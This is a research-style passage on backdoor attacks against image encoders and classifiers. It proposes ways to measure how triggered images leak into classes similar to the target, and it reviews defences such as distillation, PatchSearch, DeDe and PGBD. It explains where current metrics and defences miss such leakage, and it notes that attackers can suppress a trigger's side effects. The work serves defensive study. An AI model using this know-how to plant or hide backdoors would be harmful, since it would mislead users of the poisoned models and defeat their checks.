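| Near-class group | 1,500 (15%) | 300 (3%) | 12.0 points |

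The excess leakage is 12 points, and the leakage share is 12 / (12 + 59.8), or about 17%. The backdoor therefore added about one image to the similar classes for every five it added to the target.

### When the subtraction misleads

A very successful attack can have negative excess leakage. If it sends 99.7% of the images to the target, at most 0.3% can land in similar classes. With M₀ at 3%, the excess is then at most −2.7 points. This happens because the backdoor also sends to the target most of the images that a clean model would have put in those classes.

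It therefore helps to report the share of misses that fell in the group. In the invented example, 1,500 of the backdoored model's 4,000 misses were in the group, or 37.5%. For the clean model, the share is 300 out of 9,980, or 3%. An attack that succeeded 99.7% of the time would leave only 30 misses. If 10 of them were in the group, the share would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 51%. Images that resist such a strong trigger may also be unusual, so the fairest comparison is with the clean model's labels for those same 30 images.

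The leakage share is unreliable when an attack never reaches its target. In the MSF attack on Rottweiler, for example, the backdoored model mislabeled one fewer photo as Rottweiler than the clean model did, out of about 5,000. If similar breeds had gained 5 percentage points in that test, the leakage share would have been 100.4%, which makes no sense as a share. Researchers should omit it unless both excesses are clearly above zero.

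The share is also useless when the user's labels don't include the target, because it is then 100% for any amount of leakage. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, for example, one attack's target was a picture of the digit one, and the paper leaves the success rate blank for two downstream classifiers that sort everyday objects and traffic signs. M − M₀ would still work there if the group were made of the classes closest to the reference picture in a clean encoder.

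### Controls

Even a large excess in the near-class group doesn't show that similarity caused it, because the trigger might push images into many classes, whether or not they resemble the target. Two more tests help rule this out. The numbers used here to illustrate them are invented and extend the example.

| Encoder | Trigger on the images | Target | Ten similar classes | Ten distant classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
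| Clean | The attack's own | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Backdoored | One it wasn't trained on | 0.5% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Backdoored | The attack's own | 60.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% |

The distant classes gained half a point from the attack's own trigger, compared with 12 points for the similar ones. If they had gained 10, most of the "leakage" would have been general damage. A single distant group might be unusual by chance, so it's better to draw 999 random groups of ten distant classes and see how many gain more than the similar group. If only four do, the similar group is in the top 0.5%. The comparison is fairest if the clean model predicts the distant groups about as often as the similar group, because classifiers overuse some labels.

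*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), a study of backdoors in image generators, includes a control of this kind. The attack made the model add a small planted picture when it generated one particular class. Classes unrelated to the attacked class or the target showed no backdoor behaviour, with or without the trigger. But some versions of the attack also made the planted picture appear in images of the target class, where it didn't belong. Checking only unrelated classes would have missed this, so a test needs to include the target class as well.

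The second row of the table shows whether the encoder reacts to patches in general. Saha and colleagues' ten coloured squares would be well suited to this test, since one could train with trigger 10 and test with trigger 11. If the similar classes gained nearly as much from the wrong square, the cause would probably be a fragile encoder rather than the link between trigger and target.

Results from one target and one trigger are weak evidence about others. In the BYOL tests by Saha and colleagues, with 1% of the labels, the backdoored models produced from 289 false positives for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask". Testing each of three targets with each of three triggers would show how much of that range comes from the target and how much from the trigger. The targets should include at least one with many closely related classes and at least one with few.

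This would take nine backdoored encoders, plus perhaps three clean ones to show how much the baseline varies. Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 in about 12 hours on two graphics cards, so training all twelve would take about six days on the same equipment.

### How certain the numbers are

With 10,000 images, the 12-point excess in the example has a 95% confidence interval of about 11.2 to 12.8 points. The interval for the leakage share is about 16% to 18%. (Both treat the two models' errors as independent. Since the models see the same images, a more exact method is to resample the images many times, always keeping the two predictions for an image together.)

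These intervals are narrow because they account only for the choice of test images. Repeating the training with the same attack can change the result much more. Carlini and Terzis found in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that a model with 5 million parameters sometimes scored 5.4 on their measure of backdoor strength and sometimes 0.3.

A tight backdoor makes the number of test images even less meaningful. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, the average cosine similarity between triggered images was 0.99 in a backdoored encoder. Unless a class boundary happens to run through them, embeddings that close together will nearly all get the same label. M will then be close to either 0 or 100%, and ten thousand triggered images will provide little more information than one.

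Each trained encoder should therefore count as one observation. Suppose five encoders with the same attack have excess leakage of 4, 9, 12, 15 and 20 points. The average is still 12, but the 95% interval now runs from 4.5 to 19.5, almost ten times as wide as the interval based on images.

### A version without a cut-off

Any group of similar classes needs a cutoff, and the eleventh most similar class may be almost as close to the target as the tenth. One can instead rank all the classes twice, once by their similarity to the target and once by how many predictions they gained over the clean model, and check how well the two rankings agree. The count of a class's gains excludes images that truly belong to that class or to the target.

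Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. If there are n classes without ties, and d is the difference between a class's two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no overall relationship. The next table shows another invented example with Rottweiler as the target.

| Class | Rank by similarity | Excess predictions | Rank by excess | d² |
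|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doberman | 1 | +70 | 1 | 0 |
| German shepherd | 2 | +25 | 3 | 1 |
| Wolf | 3 | +30 | 2 | 1 |
| Goose | 4 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| Laptop | 5 | +3 | 4 | 1 |
| Teapot | 6 | −5 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of each pair of classes, gives 0.73 for the same rankings. Papers should name the measure they use, because the two aren't interchangeable. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether eight attacks ranked alike on two kinds of network. Spearman's ρ was 0.85 and Kendall's τ was 0.73.

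With a thousand classes, a rank correlation can miss even severe leakage. Suppose all of it goes to the ten classes closest to the target, and the other 989 classes gain or lose a few predictions at random. Those 989 classes are ranked randomly and far outnumber the ten that receive the leakage, so the expected correlation is only about 0.03, a value chance alone would often produce.

A running total avoids this. It adds up the excess predictions for the class most similar to the target, then for the top 5, the top 10, the top 50 and so on, until every class is included. Leakage makes the total rise steeply at the start, while general damage makes it rise slowly across the whole list. This method still needs no cut-off, and it shows how far from the target the effect reaches.

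### What existing measures leave out

Top-5 success counts an attack as successful if the target is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, so it includes some near misses that ASR excludes. If the target is Rottweiler, a triggered laptop image that scores highest for Doberman and second-highest for Rottweiler would count. An image that scores highest for teapot and second-highest for Rottweiler would also count, even though that isn't leakage. If six other dog breeds all outscored Rottweiler, top-5 success would miss one of the clearest cases of leakage.

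*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) defines a "class collateral damage rate" for attacks meant to work on only one class of images. The researchers put the trigger on 1,000 test images from each of eight other classes and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. Many of the models assigned a lot of these images to the target. The paper attributes this to similarity between the other classes and the class the attacker chose.

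Similarity therefore seems to affect both which images the trigger works on (collateral damage) and which classes the model assigns them to (leakage). Calculating H and M separately for each true class would show both effects.

Other measures don't use class labels at all. The backdoor z-score from Carlini and Terzis compares the similarity of pairs of triggered images with that of pairs of clean ones. For an encoder f and images u and v, they define it as

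$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u\oplus e),\,f(v\oplus e)\rangle-\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u),\,f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{Var}\,\langle f(u),\,f(v)\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the similarity of two embeddings. A z-score normally has the standard deviation in the denominator, not the variance, and that is probably what they used. In one of their backdoored models, the average similarity was about 0.1 for clean pairs and 0.78 for triggered ones, a difference that they describe as five standard deviations. One standard deviation would then be about 0.14. Dividing by its square would give a score of about 37, far above any that they report.

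The z-score's main advantage is that it needs less computation. To estimate success rates, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models per setting, which took about 10,000 GPU hours for three settings. With the z-score, they used eight models per setting.

The z-score doesn't directly measure attack success, although it has been treated as if it does, because images with similar embeddings needn't get the target's label. Suppose the target class is Rottweiler. If one encoder places triggered images close together among the Rottweilers, and another places them just as close together among the Dobermans, both get the same z-score. But the second attack would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% and leakage close to 100%.

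*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* measures much the same thing. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity between images from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one. This works well for detecting the backdoor, but again doesn't show which classes are nearby. One could compare triggered images with the centre of each class instead of with each other, then subtract the same figures for a clean encoder. That would show whether the images had moved towards Rottweilers, Dobermans or dogs in general, even before anyone trained a classifier.

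Tajalli and colleagues use several measures of how far apart triggered and clean inputs are inside a model. Low separation is supposed to mean that an attack is hard to detect. Triggered images that blend in with Dobermans could score as well as images that blend in with Rottweilers, so these measures don't reveal leakage either, nor does the semantic drift score.

### Publishing the whole table

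The simplest improvement would be to publish full confusion tables, with a row for every true class and a column for every predicted class. Four tables would be enough to cover the clean and backdoored models, each with and without the trigger. Readers could then calculate M for any group and check whether the choice of group had affected the result. For ImageNet-1k, each table would have a million cells, but most would be zero, so the file would be small.

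The Rottweiler experiment has no such table. *The Ripple Effect* comes closer because it gives the share of triggered texts that received particular labels, but it doesn't break those shares down by true class.

Some of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested would be good candidates for this measurement. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, they tested two attacks that leave the training labels unchanged. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, Narcissus succeeded 33.1% of the time and Grond 43.5%, which leaves many misses to examine. CIFAR-100 also comes with its classes sorted into 20 groups of five, so the four other classes in the target's group could serve as the near classes without anyone choosing them to fit the results.

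Many of the misses may have kept their true class because the trigger was too weak to move them. But these were supervised models, so a clear excess of misses in the target's group would suggest that leakage has a cause besides the geometry of contrastive encoders.

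## How to reduce mistaken-target leakage

Per-class counts would also show whether a defence had removed leakage, but papers on defences rarely include them. Researchers usually judge a repaired model by its ASR and its accuracy on clean images. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) want a secure classifier to label a triggered input by what it shows, and they treat a low ASR as equivalent to this. However, a defence can also lower the ASR by moving triggered inputs from the target class into similar classes.

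Accuracy on triggered pictures is a better guide, though few papers report it, because a leaked prediction usually lowers it as much as a prediction of the target class does.

### Training a student that never sees the trigger

Saha and colleagues do report it for their own defence. They used distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). The teacher was the backdoored encoder, and the student trained only on clean, unlabelled pictures. For each picture, the method uses the teacher's encodings to measure how similar it is to a random set of other pictures, then trains the student to reproduce those similarities. Saha and colleagues expected the student not to learn the backdoor, since none of its training pictures contained the trigger.

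The test used ImageNet-100 and MoCo v2, with the trigger on every training photo of the target class. The figures are averages over ten targets.

| Encoder | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy, trigger | Points lost | False positives for the target, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 49.9% | 46.95% | 2.95 | 22.8 |
| Backdoored | 50.1% | 31.8% | 18.3 | 1,683.2 |
| Student, 25% of the data | 44.6% | 42.0% | 2.6 | 37.9 |
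| Student, 10% of the data | 38.3% | 35.7% | 2.6 | 44.8 |
| Student, 5% of the data | 32.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 | 53.7 |

With a quarter of the data, the student had almost no false positives left, and the trigger lowered its accuracy no more than it lowered an unpoisoned model's. If the trigger had still been pushing many pictures into similar classes, accuracy should have fallen further, so the leakage probably disappeared along with the target hits.

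No per-class count confirms this. The student already got 55% of the photos wrong without the trigger, and the trigger could change one of those predictions from "modem" to "Doberman" without affecting the accuracy. There may also have been little leakage to remove. Compared with the clean model, the backdoored one made about 760 more errors on triggered photos but had 1,660 more false positives for the target, so it predicted the other classes less often overall. Distilling the ImageNet-1k Rottweiler encoder would be a harder test, because most of its extra errors fell outside the target class.

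Making the student safer also lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5 points, or by 18 points with only 5% of the data. Because the student copies the teacher's similarities between clean pictures, it may copy any distortion around the target that doesn't depend on the trigger.

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, get by with clean pictures amounting to 4% of the pretraining data. Their method, MIMIC, works as follows:

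1. The defender runs the clean pictures through the backdoored encoder and estimates how much each layer's output reveals about the final embedding. This quantity is called mutual information.
2. Layers with higher values get more weight in the copying.
3. The defender creates a student with the same structure as the teacher but random weights.
4. The student trains on the clean pictures to reduce a sum of three losses.

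$$\mathcal{L}=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

L₀ is the distance between the student's embedding of a picture and the teacher's, and L₁ is an ordinary contrastive loss. L₂ compares, layer by layer, the parts of the picture that the two networks respond to, using the weights from step 2. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

Across six combinations of datasets, MIMIC lowered the average ASR of BadEncoder from 97.67% to 8.14% without reducing clean accuracy. For the patch attack used in the Rottweiler experiment, the ASR fell from 50.68% to 9.84%. Real members of the target class would produce a rate of about 10% in a ten-class test, so the trigger no longer seems to push other inputs into the target class.

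Han and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered pictures, so it is unknown whether the leakage is gone. A low ASR doesn't show that it is, because BadEncoder's ASR was also close to zero with a badly chosen truck photo, even though the trigger still worked.

One of their checks also suggests that a student can learn a trigger it never sees. When they trained with only L₀ and L₁, the student still had an ASR of 69.04%, despite its random start and clean training data. This may be because their trigger was a plain white square. Ordinary pictures contain white patches, so the student could have learned the teacher's response to them, which is much less likely with a grid of random colours.

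A broader comparison by much the same team, *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), had weaker results. It tested four kinds of teacher, three kinds of student and six losses. Overall, distillation lowered the ASR from 80.87% to 27.51%, with a 6.35% drop in accuracy. It worked best when the team fine-tuned the teacher on clean data and gave the student some clean training before distillation. A student that starts as a copy of the backdoored encoder stays accurate but keeps the backdoor.

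### When a repair only half works

A repair that leaves an ASR of 27% could even increase leakage. In the earlier example with three classes, suppose a defence spreads out the triggered pictures, raising their standard deviation from 4 degrees to 12. The ASR falls from 99.4% to 79.8%, but the similar class's share rises from 0.6% to 20.2%, so no picture gets its true label back.

In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues tested i-CutMix, a training method that pastes random crops of other pictures onto each training picture. This seems to make the encoder rely less on any one small patch. i-CutMix weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. In one test with 0.5% of the data poisoned, false positives for the target fell from 1,709 to 242 out of 4,950 photos from other classes.

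Mistaken-target leakage doesn't show up in tests of this partial repair. Compared with a clean model trained in the same way, the trigger caused about 110 extra errors and 228 extra false positives for the target. The other classes together therefore had about 118 fewer false positives, and their total fell in all four settings tested. A few similar classes could still have gained false positives while the rest lost more. The tests also used ImageNet-100, where a target has far fewer similar classes than in ImageNet-1k.

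### Removing the poisoned pictures

The main defence from Tejankar and colleagues is PatchSearch, which searches the pretraining data for poisoned images. It needs no labels and no trusted data.

1. The defender trains an encoder on the poisoned data and sorts the pictures into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings.
2. For a given picture, a method called Grad-CAM finds the region that did most to place it in its cluster. The defender cuts out a square patch there.
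3. The defender pastes the patch onto 1,000 other pictures and counts how many jump to the patch's cluster. This count is the picture's poison score.
4. To save time, the defender scores two pictures from each cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters are left. Only about 6% of the pictures need a score.
5. The 20 highest-scoring patches serve as examples for training a classifier that searches the whole dataset for similar ones.
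6. The defender deletes what the classifier finds and trains a new encoder on the rest.

The classifier found about 98% of the poisoned pictures, and a little over half of the pictures it removed were poisoned. When the attacker has poisoned only 650 pictures out of 127,000, this removes only a small share of the clean pictures.

| Encoder and share poisoned | Accuracy with trigger, never poisoned | Backdoored | After PatchSearch | False positives for the target after PatchSearch |
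|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 64.6% | 46.9% | 64.5% | 39.8 |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 63.7% | 76.0 |
| BYOL, 0.5% | 60.6% | 35.3% | 61.5% | 33.4 |
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 46.5% | 40.9% | 46.3% | 37.2 |

This is the best evidence that any of these defences removes the trigger's whole effect, since accuracy on triggered pictures returns almost exactly to the clean model's level. In a test on photos of 101 kinds of food, many of which presumably look alike, accuracy with the trigger also recovered, rising from 12.4% to 40.7%, compared with 39.4% for a clean model. This makes sense in principle, because an encoder that has had very little training on the trigger should not learn to associate it strongly with any class, whether the target or a similar one.

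Leakage might still make the search less reliable, because the poison score counts only jumps to the patch's own cluster. A trigger that scattered pictures over several dog clusters would score lower than one that sent them all to the same cluster. Weak attacks are already hard to find. The team couldn't detect the poison reliably with MoCo v2, where the attack was weakest, so they searched with MoCo v3 and then trained MoCo v2 on the cleaned data. Counting jumps to any of the nearest few clusters might help, but that is untested.

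When the attacker has poisoned the entire target class, as in the tests with 1% poison, deleting the poison leaves almost no Rottweilers for training the new encoder. On ordinary photos, false positives for the target rose from 18.5 in the clean model to 43.4, probably because the encoder had never learned to tell the target apart from other things. These mistakes occur without a trigger, so they aren't leakage, but a defender could mistake them for the remains of a backdoor.

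PatchSearch works only on patches and requires access to the pretraining data. A backdoor can also keep working if some of the poison is missed. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang and colleagues studied poison in the user's own labelled data, with the encoder mostly fixed. One detector found 72% of the poisoned pictures, but the ASR after retraining fell only from 92% to 76%.

### Screening pictures as they arrive

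Someone who has only downloaded an encoder can instead check each picture before trusting its label. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, do this by trying to rebuild the picture from its embedding. They train a decoder on unlabelled pictures, giving it the embedding and a random 10% of the picture's area. At test time, it sees only about 1%, so it has to rely on the embedding. The error is

$$\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h\big(f(x),\,M\odot x\big)\big\rVert^2$$

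where f is the suspect encoder, h is the decoder, and M hides most of the picture. An error above 1.5 times the training average counts as a sign of a backdoor. If the trigger gives a photo of a cat the embedding of an airplane, the decoder should produce something like an airplane, or nonsense, and neither matches the cat.

DeDe never uses the predicted class, so it should catch leakage as easily as target hits. If a goose's embedding lies among the Dobermans, the rebuilt picture will look like a dog, and the mismatch will be about as large as if the embedding lay among the Rottweilers. A triggered Doberman that lands among the Rottweilers would be harder to catch, because the rebuilt picture would be nearly right. These are inferences, since Hou and colleagues don't report errors by class.

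DeDe was tested on a similar case, the DRUPE attack, which makes triggered embeddings blend in with those of ordinary pictures instead of forming a tight cluster. DeDe detected 97.6% of DRUPE's triggered pictures. A leaky trigger also leaves a loose cluster, so looseness alone shouldn't prevent DeDe from detecting it.

DeDe caught 93.1% of BadEncoder's triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 6.9% of clean ones. At those rates, if one picture in a hundred carried a trigger, only about 12% of the flagged pictures would have one. Filtering with DeDe cut BadEncoder's ASR from 100% to 1.3%, but left an ASR of 30.5% for BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP with a trigger that is hard to see.

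A newer defence for CLIP tries to erase the trigger instead of rejecting the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, cover one cell of a grid at a time and measure how far the embedding moves. They outline the objects and patches in the most sensitive cells, then paint over each region s with plausible background, which gives a new picture x̂ₛ. The score for that region is

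$$\mathrm{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat{x}_s)-f(x)\rVert+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\big(\mathrm{sim}(x,t)-\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}_s,t)\big)$$

Here T contains the k class sentences that best matched the original picture, and α and β are weights. If the score is high, CLIP classifies the repainted version instead.

This should handle leakage too, because the score doesn't depend on which class matches best. If a triggered goose matches "Doberman" best and "Rottweiler" second, both sentences can be in T, and painting over the trigger should weaken both matches. But the most sensitive region of an ordinary photo is often the animal itself, so the defense risks painting over it. Averaged over four older attacks on the ten-class STL10 dataset, the ASR fell from 98.41% to 3.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.95%.

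Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested attacks with no single target, which would defeat a defence that depended on one. The ASR fell from 81.63% to 4.38%, but it is unclear what they counted as a success. It can't have been every wrong label, since the model got 43% of clean pictures wrong. Their other dataset, Imagenette, has only ten classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart, and just one is a dog, so it couldn't have shown leakage between breeds.

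Both defences leave the encoder as it was, so neighbourhood drift would continue to affect ordinary pictures.

### Steering away from one class

Some defences need to know the target. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, repair supervised classifiers with a method called PGBD. They first use Neural Cleanse to guess the target class t. From a small clean dataset, they then calculate a prototype P for each class, which is the average of its pictures' activations in a late layer. The direction from class c to the target is

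$$V_c=P_t-P_c$$

The defender fine-tunes the model with its usual loss plus a penalty:

$$L_s=\cos\big(\nabla L_p,\,V_c\big),\qquad L_p=\lVert f(x)-P_c\rVert^2$$

The gradient of Lₚ points from the class's prototype to the picture, so the penalty is high when the picture lies on the side of its class that faces the target. Fine-tuning discourages pictures from lying there.

On CIFAR-100, this lowered the attack success rate of a BadNets attack from 86.98% to 0.01% and reduced clean accuracy by about 3 points. On a 200-class dataset, the attack success rate was still 18.39%, and accuracy dropped by almost 9 points.

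A defence built around one over-predicted class may also reduce leakage into similar classes. In the three-class example, the directions from the unrelated class to the target and to the similar class differ by only 10 degrees, so a penalty on moving geese towards Rottweilers should also limit their movement towards Dobermans. The repair might therefore work even if Neural Cleanse identified the wrong breed as the target.

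Naming an unrelated class, or none, would be a worse mistake. If goose, Rottweiler and teapot are all equally far apart, the directions from goose to the other two differ by 60 degrees, so steering geese away from teapot would do much less to keep them from being classified as dogs. In a small label set, leakage could also leave no class standing out, as the first section explained.

Amula and colleagues also describe a version that works without a known target. It treats each class as the target in turn, so Doberman gets the same treatment as Rottweiler. It did about as well as the original, and it cut the ASR from 85.06% to 1.04% in an attack that sent each class to the next one on the list. This version is preferable against leakage, but it is slow with many classes because each one takes at least one pass through the data. The team suggests cycling through only the most likely targets,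 which may well include the target's lookalikes if the trigger leaks.

These are all expectations, because the paper reports only clean accuracy and ASR. Its summary score can't reveal leakage either:

$$\Gamma=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-\max\!\Big(\tfrac{CA_P-CA_D}{CA_P},0\Big)+\max\!\Big(\tfrac{ASR_P-ASR_D}{ASR_P},0\Big)\right]$$

CA is clean accuracy, and P and D denote the poisoned and defended models. A perfect defence scores 1, but so would one that changed every Rottweiler prediction on a triggered picture to Doberman without changing any predictions on clean pictures.

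### Merging similar labels

A user could also remove leakage by merging the target label with the similar labels that inputs leak into, but this wouldn't make the model any safer. In the invented confusion table from the first section, merging Rottweiler and Doberman into "dog" would cut the leakage to zero and raise the ASR from 40% to 66%, while the same 210 images would still have the wrong label.

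Merging similar classes can even help an attacker, who would no longer need to care which of them the model chose. When Saha and colleagues targeted ten kinds of cat at once, the three most affected classes collected 2,707 false positives. With a single "cat" label, predictions for any real cats among these would count as correct. But ImageNet-1k has only 13 kinds of cat, with 50 validation photos each, so at least 2,057 of the false positives were photos of something else.

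Low leakage is not evidence that a model is safe. A more precise attack also leaks less, and an attacker can use training to remove a trigger's side effects while keeping the backdoor, as with the language models.

Merging may be more useful during a scan. In the first section's example with five labels, Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor because three dog breeds all had small patterns. If the defender treats the breeds as one group and keeps only the group's smallest pattern, the pattern sizes are 10, 60 and 62, and the dog group scores about 17, far above the threshold of 2. Even in a clean model, a group of classes is easier to reach than a single class, so the defender would need to compare groups of similar size or also run the scan on a clean model.
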